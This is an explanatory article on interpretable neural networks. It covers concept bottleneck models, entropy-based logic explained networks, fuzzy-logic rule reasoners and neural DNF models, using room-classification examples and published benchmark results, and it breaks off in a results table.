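# Explaining neural networks with logical rules and disentangled layers

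## Concepts, logical formulas and hidden layers

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "bedroom", through a long series of arithmetic steps that nobody wrote by hand. Researchers in explainable AI look for descriptions of those steps that a person can read and check. Some describe a prediction with a logical formula over named properties of the input, such as "the network outputs 'bedroom' if there is a bed and no stove". Others change the network so that its internal parts correspond to such properties from the start. The two efforts are connected, because a formula about beds and stoves explains a network only if something inside the network represents beds and stoves.

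### Layers, units and what they respond to

The network computes in layers of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The activations of one layer are the coordinates of a point in its latent space, which has one axis per unit. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's labels match the correct labels on a large set of examples.

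Training does not assign meanings to hidden units. It adjusts the network to output the correct label, and a network that spreads its evidence for a bed over fifty units can do this as well as one with a single bed unit.

Some units match things that people have words for. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied two image classifiers, one for 205 kinds of scene and one for 1000 kinds of object. They showed paid workers the 60 image regions that activated each unit most strongly, and asked them to name the common theme and mark the regions that did not fit. For about 60% of the units in each layer, more than three quarters of the regions fitted the theme, though the test covered only each unit's strongest responses. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, reproduce an example of a unit without a single theme,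 which responds strongly to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings. Labelling this unit "dining table" could lead people to misinterpret its response to a photograph of a temple.

A unit of this kind is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated concepts. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, treats the cause as an open question. It says that interpretations of polysemantic units are more likely to be wrong or incomplete, and that attackers can exploit these units to fool the network.

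Even a unit with a clear theme may match the concept it is named after only loosely. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) examined the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of another scene classifier and found matches for 51 object classes, although the training data had no object labels. The study scored each match by dividing the area where the unit's response and the object overlap by the total area they cover. It counted scores of at least 4% as matches, and its airplane unit scored 9%.

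### Concepts and formulas

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues also shows why it makes sense to explain a scene classifier in terms of objects. They removed objects from a photograph one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the correct label's score least, until the network changed its answer. In bedroom photographs, the bed remained at the end in 87% of cases, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. The network evidently relies on beds to recognize bedrooms, regardless of which units detect them.

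A concept, in the sense that matters here, is a property with a name people understand that can be true or false of an input. Take a classifier that sorts photographs of rooms, with three concepts: bed, lamp and stove. Each photograph makes each concept true or false, which gives eight possible combinations. Suppose the classifier outputs "bedroom" on these:

| Bed | Lamp | Stove | Bedroom? |
|---|---|---|---|
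| true | true | false | yes |
| true | false | false | yes |
| true | true | true | no |
| true | false | true | no |
| false | true | false | no |
| false | false | false | no |
| false | true | true | no |
| false | false | true | no |

Three connectives are enough to write this table as a formula. AND (written ∧) makes a statement that is true when both parts are true, OR (∨) one that is true when at least one part is, and NOT (¬) reverses true and false. For a photograph with a bed, a lamp and no stove, the first row gives

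bed ∧ lamp ∧ ¬stove.

This is a local explanation, an explanation of one prediction. A global explanation covers all predictions of a class, and the simplest way to get one is to join the local explanations with OR:

(bed ∧ lamp ∧ ¬stove) ∨ (bed ∧ ¬lamp ∧ ¬stove).

A formula of this shape, an OR of ANDs in which any concept may be negated, is in disjunctive normal form (DNF). Every true-or-false function of a finite list of concepts has a DNF, since one can always write out the rows that give "yes". The result is often longer than necessary. In the room example, the lamp appears once as true and once as false, so it makes no difference, and the formula shrinks to bed ∧ ¬stove, meaning that a room with a bed and no stove is a bedroom. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm shortens larger formulas in the same way.

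*PyTorch, Explain!* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021), which describes a software library for such explanations, gives the example of a picture that shows only a face, with the explanation (nose ∧ lips) → human. The one-way arrow means that other features can also lead to the same label, such as feet, hair and ears for a person seen from behind. A two-way arrow (↔) makes the stronger claim that the formula covers every case of the label. The paper's example is snow ∧ tree ↔ wolf, a formula that would show that the training photographs of wolves had all been taken in snowy woods. The room rule is also meant in the two-way sense, with "if" short for "exactly if".

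### Why "first-order" formulas are mostly propositional

Many papers in this field describe the formulas they extract as first-order logic, though the formulas usually contain less than the term implies. Propositional logic combines whole statements with AND, OR and NOT, as in the room example. First-order logic adds variables, predicates that apply to one or several objects, and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), a propositional system evaluates specific statements, while a first-order rule has variables that can stand for any object, including one that never occurred in training.

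A typical formula comes from Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Explained Networks*:

∀c: person(c) ↔ head(c) ∧ hands(c) ∧ body(c).

Here c stands for the concept values of one input. Every predicate has the same single argument, and the only quantifier is the "for all inputs" in front. Ciravegna and colleagues omit both for brevity and write person ↔ head ∧ hands ∧ body. This loses nothing, because the formula is propositional and is understood to hold for every input.

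*Relational Concept Bottleneck Models* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) gives the rule that Abe is Bart's grandparent if someone is both Abe's child and Bart's parent. This rule relates several people, including one it doesn't name, and a formula over properties of a single input cannot do that. In the room example, "there is a lamp next to the bed" raises the same problem. A designer can add "lamp next to bed" as a fourth concept, but the formula then treats it as a single statement with no logical connection to "lamp" or "bed".

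### The concept bottleneck model

The concepts so far have been properties of the photograph, which a network that starts from pixels has to compute. The best-known design for this is the concept bottleneck model, a network trained to predict named concepts first and then the label from those concepts only. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this older idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They applied it to knee x-rays, with 10 clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and to photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour.

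The model consists of a concept encoder g, which maps the raw input x to concept values c, and a label predictor f, which maps those values to the label y, so the whole prediction is f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues build such a model from an ordinary network by resizing a hidden layer to have one unit per concept. They then add a second training objective that pushes each unit towards the correct value of its concept. Training therefore requires examples with both concept labels and final labels, but the trained model can make predictions for new inputs without either.

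For the room classifier, the concept encoder might give a photograph the values 0.9 for bed, 0.7 for lamp and 0.1 for stove. With a threshold of 0.5, these become true, true and false, and the rule gives "bedroom". The design also lets a person intervene by setting a concept value by hand and watching how the prediction changes. Setting stove to 1 should turn "bedroom" into "not bedroom". A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct the model in the same way. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the usual practice for a unit with an unbounded score is to set it to the 5th percentile of its observed scores for "false" and the 95th for "true". Because an intervention only changes a number inside the model, it gives no evidence about how stoves and bedrooms are related in the world.

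Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent training fits the label predictor on the true concept values and the concept encoder separately.
- Sequential training fits the concept encoder first and then fits the label predictor on its output.
- Joint training fits both at once and minimises the label error plus λ times the concept error, where λ is a number that the designer chooses.

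With a large λ, the concept units closely represent the concepts they are named after. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels lose their influence and the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer. For the bird dataset, Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01, the value that gave the best label accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high.

In the sequential and joint versions, the label predictor also receives graded scores, whereas a formula uses only true and false. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) point out in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* that the concept values (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both become (false, true). A formula therefore gives the same result for both inputs, even if the network treats them differently.

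### Two meanings of disentanglement

A layer whose units each carry one concept is called disentangled, but researchers use this word for two different properties. In work on generative models, which produce new images from random numbers, disentanglement means statistical independence: changing one internal number doesn't change the distribution of the others. Rudin and colleagues report that such models have separated age, pose and identity in pictures of faces without labels for any of them. They also report that the models fail on whole scenes, and suggest that one reason is that objects in a scene are not independent, since beds and lamps, for example, tend to occur together.

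In work on explaining classifiers, a layer is disentangled if all its information about each concept passes through the unit for that concept. For example, information about lamps passes only through the lamp unit, not through the bed unit or an unnamed unit. Rudin and colleagues write this as a constraint on training. Logical explanations need this property because a formula that mentions "lamp" refers to one unit. From here on, "disentangled" has this meaning.

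An accurate bed unit and an accurate lamp unit will be correlated, because bedrooms contain both objects. This correlation is a defect under the independence definition, but not necessarily under the routing definition, as long as the network's information about the lamp passes through the lamp unit. In practice, researchers do not always separate the two definitions. Rudin and colleagues take correlated concept units as a sign that information is still mixed, and the method of *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) removes correlations within a layer before rotating the axes to match the concepts. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues compared concept-based explanation with the generative work in *Is Disentanglement all you need?* (2021), and knew of no earlier systematic comparison. They found that leading methods of both kinds could need a lot of data and could depend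 heavily on the task.

### Two gaps

In a concept bottleneck model, each unit in the bottleneck has a name, and the label depends only on these units. The model therefore seems to explain itself, but two things can still go wrong.

A concept unit may not detect the concept it is named after. A unit named "stove" might respond to tiled walls and still be right most of the time, because stoves and tiles are both common in kitchens. Concept accuracy on test photographs would look good, and Koh and colleagues concede in a footnote that a skewed test set can hide such a shortcut. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied post-hoc explanation methods, which examine a network after training, to models of this kind and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Concept values can also leak, meaning that they carry information about the label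 beyond the concepts they are named for. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) argue that even recent versions bypass the bottleneck entirely when only linear steps connect the concept values to the label, and they insert a non-linear layer to prevent this. A formula such as "bedroom if bed and not stove" may reproduce every output of the label predictor and still mislead its reader if the stove unit detects tiles.

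The step from concepts to label may also remain opaque, even when every unit represents the concept it is named after. Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network as the label predictor for the x-rays, and its weights are no easier to read than any other network's. For the birds they used a single linear layer, which gives each concept a weight for each species. Rudin and colleagues object that a linear layer may be too simple for the task, and they note that linear predictors benefited less than non-linear ones when people corrected the concept values. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) still allows the second step to be either an interpretable function or a black-box network. With three concepts, running the label predictor on all eight combinations reveals the rule. The 112 bird concepts have about 5 × 10³³ combinations, so a readable formula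 has to come from a small sample of them or from constraints on the network itself.

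## Extracting a formula from a concept layer

Ciravegna and colleagues use the name "logic explained networks" for a family of label predictors that take concept values between 0 and 1. These networks keep formulas short by limiting how many concepts each class depends on during training and by including only combinations that occur in the data in the truth table. In the version from Barbiero and colleagues' 2021 paper on entropy-based explanations, a single layer, called the entropy layer, applies the training constraint. The network makes its predictions with ordinary arithmetic, and a separate procedure derives the formula after training. Models that execute their own rules don't need this procedure.

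The inputs must already be concepts. They can be raw data divided into categories, such as "high age" in a hospital record, or the output of a concept encoder. Both papers describe this as the main limitation, because image datasets often need extra labelling before the method can be applied.

### How the entropy layer selects concepts

The entropy layer is the first layer of the label predictor, and each class has its own copy. For the class "bedroom", the layer first measures how relevant each concept j is by adding up the absolute values of the weights that lead from it to the next units (the L1 norm):

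γⱼ = |w₁ⱼ| + |w₂ⱼ| + …

Absolute values matter here because a stove counts against "bedroom" and so has negative weights, yet it is highly relevant. A softmax function then turns these sums into shares that add up to 1:

αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σₗ exp(γₗ/τ)

The designer sets the temperature τ. A low temperature gives nearly the whole share to the most relevant concept, and a high one makes the shares almost equal. Finally, the layer divides every share by the largest one, which gives each concept a score rⱼ between 0 and 1. With invented weights, two units in the layer and τ = 0.7, the room example looks like this:

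| Concept | Weights | γ | α | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 1.3, 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Lamp | 0.9, −0.7 | 1.6 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Stove | −1.2, −0.7 | 1.9 | 0.36 | 0.87 |

The layer first multiplies each concept value by its score. For a photograph with the values 0.9 for bed, 0.7 for lamp and 0.1 for stove, the products are 0.90, 0.40 and 0.09. The layer then computes the usual weighted sums and passes them to the ordinary layers of the network.

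Nothing so far forces the network to use few concepts. That is the job of an extra term in the training objective, the entropy of the shares:

H = −Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ

The entropy is zero when one concept has all the relevance and largest when all concepts are equally relevant. In the example it is 1.07, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three concepts. Training minimises the label error plus λ times the sum of the entropies of all classes. Because the lamp adds nothing to the prediction, training can shrink the lamp's weights to lower the entropy without raising the label error. Shrinking the stove's weights would raise the label error.

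An older alternative is to penalise the absolute values of the weights. Barbiero and colleagues compared the two penalties on eight training examples with four true-or-false features, where one label depended only on the first two features. The older penalty left the irrelevant third feature with a score of about 0.99 for that label, while the entropy penalty shrank the scores of irrelevant features to zero.

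A concept can appear in the formula only if its score r is at least 0.5. The definitions above imply that rⱼ = exp((γⱼ − γmax)/τ), so a concept passes if its γ is within about 0.69τ of the largest one. At τ = 0.7 this margin is 0.49, and the lamp passes because its γ is 0.4 below the bed's. If further training lowers the lamp's γ to 1.2, its score drops to 0.32 and it no longer appears in the formula. Barbiero and colleagues set τ to 0.7 for two of their datasets and to 5 for the other two, where the margin is about 3.5. The number of concepts in a formula therefore depends partly on τ, which the designer chooses.

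### From truth table to formula

The extraction procedure runs a set of examples through the trained network and rounds the concept values and the outputs at 0.5. Suppose the lamp is still among the selected concepts, and six photographs give these results:

| Photograph | Bed | Lamp | Stove | Row after rounding | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | true, true, false | 0.94 (yes) |
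| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | true, true, false | 0.90 (yes) |
| C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | true, false, false | 0.81 (yes) |
| D | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | true, true, true | 0.22 (no) |
| E | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | false, true, true | 0.05 (no) |
| F | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | false, false, true | 0.03 (no) |

Barbiero and colleagues call this an empirical truth table. Unlike the complete table for the room classifier, it can repeat a row, as with A and B, and it lacks three of the eight possible combinations.

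The procedure then works as it does with a complete table. Photographs A and B both give bed ∧ lamp ∧ ¬stove, and C gives bed ∧ ¬lamp ∧ ¬stove. Joined with OR, these two conjunctions again simplify to bed ∧ ¬stove. Real data may produce many more conjunctions, so the procedure ranks them by the number of examples they cover and adds them one at a time as long as the formula's accuracy on a validation set improves. Ciravegna and colleagues explain that rare conjunctions may come from outliers.

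*PyTorch, Explain!*, the paper on the software library for these networks, shows the whole procedure in a 44-line program. The program trains a network on the four combinations of two inputs, each labelled true if exactly one input is true, and extracts (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂) ∨ (x₂ ∧ ¬x₁). The truth table is complete in this example, which is rarely the case with more concepts.

### Where the formula and the network can disagree

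The formula outputs "no" for any combination that never occurred, because it includes only observed "yes" rows. No photograph in the example shows a room with no bed, lamp or stove, but the network might well output "bedroom" for such a room. Ciravegna and colleagues state that they assume the rules hold for unseen combinations.

Two published rules for recognising even digits illustrate the problem. The entropy network yields five conjunctions, one for each even digit, and each requires that digit to be true and the other nine to be false. Another logic explained network yields

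even ↔ ¬one ∧ ¬three ∧ ¬five ∧ ¬seven ∧ ¬nine.

The two formulas agree on every image in which the concept encoder finds exactly one digit. If a smudged image leaves all ten concept values below 0.5, the long formula outputs "not even" and the short one outputs "even".

Rounding causes a different kind of disagreement. The network may output "no" for "bedroom" at a stove value of 0.45 and "yes" at 0.05. Both values round to 0, so they share a row, and the single "yes" puts that row into the formula, which then outputs "bedroom" for both. Barbiero and colleagues suggest splitting a concept into finer ones, such as "possible stove" and "clear stove", which makes the formula longer. The graded values can also leak information about the label.

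Concepts that the formula omits still affect the prediction. The 0.5 cut-off applies only to the truth table. In the network itself, a lamp concept with a score of 0.32 still contributes about a third of its value, which later layers can use.

Selecting conjunctions may widen the gap further. Barbiero and colleagues define a formula's accuracy by how well it identifies the correct class, not by how well it matches the network. A conjunction that reproduces one of the network's systematic errors would lower this accuracy, so the procedure would tend to leave it out. Omitting it would make the formula classify better but describe the network less accurately.

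Since each class has its own scores and its own formula, the formulas for two opposite classes need not be opposites. For intensive-care patients, the entropy network produced these two rules:

- recovers ↔ ¬liver disease ∧ ¬stroke ∧ ¬malignancy
- does not recover ↔ malignancy ∨ (high age ∧ ¬normal intravenous fluids on day one)

A young stroke patient with no malignancy satisfies neither rule. An elderly patient with none of the three conditions but an abnormal fluid value satisfies both.

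### Results from 2021

Barbiero and colleagues tested the entropy network on four tasks:

- MIMIC-II contains the records of 32,536 intensive-care patients, which the authors converted into 90 true-or-false features. The task is to predict whether a patient recovers.
- V-Dem describes the political systems of 202 countries from 1789 to 2020. The task is to separate electoral democracies from other regimes, and the explanations use 82 mid-level indices such as freedom of expression.
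- MNIST even/odd uses images of handwritten digits. An image network detects the digit, and the entropy network decides from the ten digit concepts whether it is even.
- CUB is the bird dataset from the concept bottleneck experiments, with 11,788 photographs. The authors counted an attribute as present only if at least half of the photographs of the species had it, and they kept 108 of the original 312 attributes.

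They compared the network with a decision tree, which classifies by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, and with a black-box neural network. On the two image tasks the black box predicted the label directly from the pixels. All figures are means over five splits of the data, in per cent except for the last row:

| | MIMIC-II | V-Dem | MNIST even/odd | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, entropy network | 79.05 | 94.51 | 99.81 | 92.95 |
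| Accuracy, decision tree | 77.53 | 85.61 | 99.75 | 81.62 |
| Accuracy, black-box network | 77.81 | 94.53 | 99.72 | 93.10 |
| Accuracy of the formulas (mean F1) | 66.93 | 89.88 | 99.62 | 95.24 |
| Fidelity of the formulas | 79.11 | 90.90 | 99.63 | 99.86 |
| Consistency of the formulas | 28.75 | 46.25 | 100.00 | 35.52 |
| Terms per formula | 3.50 | 3.10 | 50.00 | 3.74 |

The entropy network was about as accurate as the black box on all four tasks. Its lead on MIMIC-II was smaller than the margin of error. The comparison with the decision trees is uneven because the authors limited the trees' depth to keep their rules short, allowing five levels of questions on the two-class tasks and 30 on the bird data. Even so, the trees' formulas had between 30 and 67 terms on average.

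Bayesian rule lists, a method that selects the best rules from a set of candidates, produced more accurate formulas than the entropy network on all four tasks. But these formulas were longer, with an average of 1,352 terms for the digits. On the bird data, training and extraction took about three days with Bayesian rule lists and less than three minutes with the entropy network.

Barbiero and colleagues define a model's accuracy as how well it identifies the target classes on unseen data. The network's 92.95% on the bird dataset, CUB, could therefore be the share of photographs it assigned to the right species or an average over 200 separate yes-or-no decisions. They define the accuracy of the formulas precisely, as the mean of the F1 scores for each class. An F1 score combines how many of a formula's "yes" answers are right with how many members of the class it finds. The two measures are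 not interchangeable. A decision tree predicts by its own rules, so the tree and its rules should be equally accurate, but on CUB the tree scores 81.62% and its rules 89.36%.

The 99.86% fidelity on CUB is similarly hard to interpret. If it counts a yes-or-no decision for every species, a formula that always outputs "no" would match the network about 99.5% of the time, since each photograph shows only one of 200 species. An older network scored 77.34% on the same measure, which suggests that fidelity isn't counted this way, but the definition doesn't make this clear. The figures for the two-class tasks are easier to interpret. For example, the formula and the network give different answers for about one patient in five.

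Consistency measures how often the same concepts reappear in the formulas across networks trained on different splits of the data. On MIMIC-II it is only 28.75%, even though the splits overlap heavily. The perfect score on MNIST means little because every formula there mentions all ten digits.

A formula can be faithful even when consistency is low, since two networks can rely on different concepts and each formula can describe its own network correctly. But low consistency limits what a reader can conclude about the world. A doctor who reads that patients recover if they have no liver disease, stroke or malignancy learns something about one trained network, and another training run on mostly the same patients may produce a rule with other conditions. One likely reason is that many medical features, like many features of a bird, occur together, and the entropy penalty favors using only a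 few of them. A concept's absence from the formula is therefore weak evidence that the concept doesn't matter.

### The psi network and other variants

Ciravegna and several co-authors published the psi (ψ) network, the predecessor of the entropy network, in 2020. It has the more ambitious goal of giving a formula for every hidden unit. All its units use the sigmoid function, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1 and can be rounded to false or true. Halfway through training, the method removes all but a few of each unit's incoming connections (Barbiero and colleagues kept three or four). Each unit then has a small truth table, and substituting the hidden units' formulas into the output unit's formula gives a formula over the input concepts. In the two-input example above, one hidden unit can compute ¬x₁ ∧ x₂, another x₁ ∧ ¬x₂, and the output unit joins them with OR.

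The design makes the network readable unit by unit, but the combined formulas described it poorly. Ciravegna and colleagues tested it together with two other variants, and they report the same figures for decision trees as the entropy paper, so the fidelity values (in per cent) can stand side by side:

| | Psi | Entropy | Mu | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 51.63 | 79.11 | 88.37 | 75.62 |
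| V-Dem | 69.67 | 90.90 | 94.73 | 96.36 |
| MNIST even/odd | 65.68 | 99.63 | 99.83 | 99.85 |
| CUB | 77.34 | 99.86 | 95.21 | 89.28 |

On the MIMIC-II task, which has two possible answers, the psi network's formula agreed with the network only about half the time. Ciravegna and colleagues blame the heavy pruning, which they say limits what the network can learn. This seems to be only part of the explanation. In their digit experiment, the psi network classified 99.80% of the digits correctly, within a tenth of a point of the other variants, but its formulas were only 65.64% accurate. Most of the loss in that experiment must occur when the network is translated into formulas. Rounding is a plausible cause, because the psi network rounds at every layer and the errors can add up.

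The mu (μ) network removes weak concepts from the network itself, also halfway through training, and then continues to train. A removed concept can no longer influence the prediction, which closes one of the gaps described above. On MIMIC-II, the mu network's formulas had higher fidelity than the entropy network's but were more than four times as long. Their consistency was 71.43% on MIMIC-II and 76.92% on CUB.

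The ReLU network leaves the trained weights unchanged. Its hidden units output either zero or their weighted sum, so for any input the network reduces to one linear formula followed by the output function. The method selects the relevant concepts for that input using the formula's weights. The ReLU network was the most accurate of the three variants that Ciravegna and colleagues tested, but the selected concepts can change from one photograph to the next, and the class formulas become long when the procedure combines the rules for individual photographs.

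### Further tests and extensions

A logic explained network can also learn to copy the predictions of an existing black-box classifier, and its formula then serves as a post-hoc explanation of that classifier. Ciravegna and colleagues tried this on MIMIC-II. Several of their figures, including the mu network's fidelity of 88.37%, are identical to those for the network that classified the patients directly, so the experiment adds little independent evidence.

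They also used the bird formulas to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. They trained an image network to predict both species and attributes, and rejected a photograph if the predictions violated the formulas. This raised the network's accuracy under attack considerably, and the detailed formulas of the ReLU network helped most. The formulas came from networks other than the one being protected, so the result indicates that they capture real regularities between attributes and species, but not that they describe how any particular network reaches its answer.

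*Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022) extends the entropy network to graph neural networks, whose inputs are nodes and the connections between them, as in a molecule. The entropy layer still produces the formula, but the network learns the concepts during training instead of taking them from a designer's list. The architecture pushes each set of concept values towards a single active concept, so most of the selection happens before the entropy layer. The learned concepts have no names, so a reader has to work out what each one stands for before using the formula.

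## Networks whose final stage is a set of rules

Some networks compute their label by evaluating a logical rule, so the reader can see the rule that produced the prediction. In contrast, a separate procedure extracts the formula from an entropy layer after training, and that formula can disagree with the network it describes. Even when the network evaluates the rule itself, the reader may not know why it applied that rule to a given input or what its concept values represent.

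### Logic with degrees of truth

An ordinary AND jumps from 0 to 1, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives training no direction in which to adjust the weights. Fuzzy logic gets around this by replacing true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and the connectives with arithmetic. NOT x becomes 1 − x. AND and OR have several versions, and the last two columns below show what each version gives for bed ∧ ¬stove:

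| Version | x AND y | x OR y | Bed 0.9, stove 0.1 | Bed 0.6, stove 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | xy | x + y − xy | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, x + y − 1) | min(1, x + y) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Gödel | min(x, y) | max(x, y) | 0.90 | 0.60 |

All three agree with ordinary logic when every value is exactly 0 or 1, but they can give different answers for values in between. In the last column, rounding at 0.5 makes the bed true and the stove false, so ordinary logic outputs "bedroom". The Gödel version also gives a value above 0.5, but the other two give values below it. A network that executes a rule in product or Łukasiewicz logic can therefore contradict the same rule read as ordinary logic. Gödel logic avoids this, except for ties at 0.5, because min and max only select one of the values.

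The choice of fuzzy logic also affects training. In product logic, the slope of the AND with respect to one input is the product of all the others, so with ten inputs at 0.5 it is about 0.002. The Łukasiewicz AND has zero slope when its output is 0, and the Gödel AND passes a gradient back only to its smallest input.

### A rule written for each input

A concept bottleneck model can lose accuracy because it represents each concept with a single truth degree. Some later models therefore add an embedding for each concept, a list of numbers that can hold more detail about the concept in a given input. These numbers have no names, so a prediction computed from them is hard to interpret. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna et al., 2023) proposes a compromise called the Deep Concept Reasoner, which uses the embeddings only to build a rule and then evaluates the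 rule on the truth degrees.

Each class has two small networks that read the embedding of every concept in turn. One outputs the concept's role, which is 1 if the concept should appear as it is and 0 if the rule should negate it. The other outputs its relevance, which is 1 if the concept belongs in the rule and 0 if not. The model then computes

prediction = AND over all concepts of (¬relevance ∨ (role ↔ concept value)).

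Suppose that, for the photograph with the values 0.9 for bed, 0.7 for lamp and 0.1 for stove, the two networks make the bed relevant and positive, the stove relevant and negative, and the lamp irrelevant. The bed keeps its 0.9, the stove becomes 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the lamp becomes 1, which has no effect in an AND. With the Gödel version, which Barbiero and colleagues use in their experiments, the prediction is 0.9 and the rule is bed ∧ ¬stove.

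Every step has a usable slope, so training can use the label error to adjust both networks and, if desired, the concept encoder. A softmax scores each concept's relevance relative to the others, which keeps the rules short. Barbiero and colleagues report an improvement of up to 25% over earlier interpretable concept-based models on difficult benchmarks. They also report that the model rediscovered known rules even without concept labels in training. *CLMN* (2025), which applies the same pair of networks to text, predicts that a classifier using only the rules would perform badly because it doesn't make full use of the feature vectors.

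A reader can follow how the rule is evaluated but not how the networks produce it. Two photographs can have the same truth degrees but different embeddings, so the role network can produce bed ∧ ¬stove for one and ¬bed ∧ ¬stove for the other. If both photographs show a bed and no stove, the model outputs "bedroom" for the first and "not bedroom" for the second. In principle, then, the two small networks can produce either answer for any photograph, whatever its concept values. The rule accurately describes the last step of the computation, but the networks may already have determined the answer from the embeddings.

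This also limits the global explanation. Barbiero and colleagues round the rules from the training data and join them with OR. Suppose one training photograph yields bed ∧ ¬stove and another, with the bed out of view, yields lamp ∧ ¬stove. The combined formula then covers an office with a lamp and no stove, although the model might generate a different rule for the office and reject that photograph.

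### A rule chosen from a fixed store

*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) presents the concept-based memory reasoner, a model with a concept encoder, a selector and a learned rulebook that stays the same for all inputs. The selector is a neural network that takes the raw input and gives each rule a probability. Each rule is an AND in which every concept is positive, negative or irrelevant, and the model evaluates the selected rule on the concept values.

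Training maximises the probability of the correct concepts and the correct label. The probability of the correct label is the sum, over all rules, of the probability of selecting a rule times the probability that the rule gives that label. This sum uses the true concept values from the training data instead of the encoder's output, so the label error doesn't directly push the encoder to leak label information into the concept values. The selector can still use anything in the input. Debot and colleagues also want each selected rule to resemble the input's concept pattern, but only for members of the class.

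During training, people can add their own rules to the rulebook or, to prevent a known bias, forbid a concept from playing a positive role in a rule. Debot and colleagues report that their model balances accuracy and interpretability better than earlier concept-based models.

The main advantage of a fixed rulebook is that a program can check it before anyone uses the model. Suppose the book for "bedroom" contains only these two rules:

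1. bed ∧ ¬stove
2. bed ∧ lamp

Let s₁ and s₂ mean that the selector has chosen rule 1 or rule 2. Exactly one of them is true, and the whole label predictor is the formula

bedroom ↔ (s₁ ∧ bed ∧ ¬stove) ∨ (s₂ ∧ bed ∧ lamp).

A standard verification tool can prove that the model never outputs "bedroom" when the bed value is false, because both rules require a bed. It can also show that the model can output "bedroom" when a stove is present, because rule 2 allows a stove. These results hold for every possible input and every behaviour of the selector. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) describes the same kind of check for a model that also infers some concepts from others. Its example is checking that a bird predicted to have black wings is never also predicted to have white wings or labelled "pigeon".

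In the worst case, such a rulebook can explain very little. Debot and colleagues prove in the memory reasoner paper that their model can imitate any yes-or-no classifier, whatever the concepts are. The proof needs only three rules: one that is always true, one that requires every concept and one that forbids every concept. The selector picks the first rule to output "yes" and, to output "no", picks one of the other two that is false for the input. Debot and colleagues note that in this case the selector "simply becomes a proxy for y", the label.

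A reader would easily spot those three rules, but rules that look sensible leave the selector similar freedom. If the book contains bed ∧ ¬stove and bed ∧ stove, the selector can decide the label of any photograph with a bed, because exactly one of the two rules is true for each such photograph. Explanations of negative predictions are especially weak. Debot and colleagues say that when an example is not in the class, the selected rule need not represent the example's concepts, so a failed rule may have little to do with why the selector chose it.

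### Rules stored in the weights

A model without a selector applies the same rules to every input. Neural disjunctive normal form models do this with one layer of AND units and one layer of OR units, and their rules come from the weights. The Transparent Explainable Logic Layer (TELL) also gets its rules from its weights.

*Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which true is 1 and false is −1. An AND unit adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, and counts as true if the result is positive. The bias always equals the largest absolute weight minus the sum of all absolute weights. For example, a unit with the weights 6 for bed and −6 for stove computes bed ∧ ¬stove. Its bias is 6 − 12 = −6. A bed without a stove gives 12 − 6 = 6, which is true. If one of the two conditions fails, the result is 0 − 6 = −6, which is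 false.

Training rarely produces such clean weights, even with a penalty that pulls them towards −6, 0 and 6. For example, a unit might have a bias of −12 and weights of 6 for bed, −6 for stove and 2 each for lamp, window and curtain. The result is 6 when the stove is absent and the other four items are present, and each condition that fails lowers it by twice the size of its weight. If one of the lamp, window and curtain is missing, the result is 2, which still counts as true, but if two are missing, it is −2, which counts as false. The unit therefore requires a bed, no stove and at least two of the other three items.

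No single AND expresses this. The older translation method picks a cut-off, sets smaller weights to 0 and turns the rest into ±6. A low cut-off yields a rule that requires all five conditions, and a high one yields bed ∧ ¬stove. Both change what the unit does. Baugh and colleagues call such a unit entangled and split it into several smaller AND units, here one for each pair of items:

- bed ∧ ¬stove ∧ lamp ∧ window
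- bed ∧ ¬stove ∧ lamp ∧ curtain
- bed ∧ ¬stove ∧ window ∧ curtain

They prove that such a split always exists and that it exactly matches the original unit if the inputs are strictly true or false. A rule can omit conditions as long as their absolute weights add up to less than half the largest absolute weight, which gives a direct way to search for the shortest rules.

They compared the two methods on ten datasets. These are four of the results, with F1 scores between 0 and 1:

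| Dataset | F1 of the network | Loss with a cut-off | Loss with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.029 |
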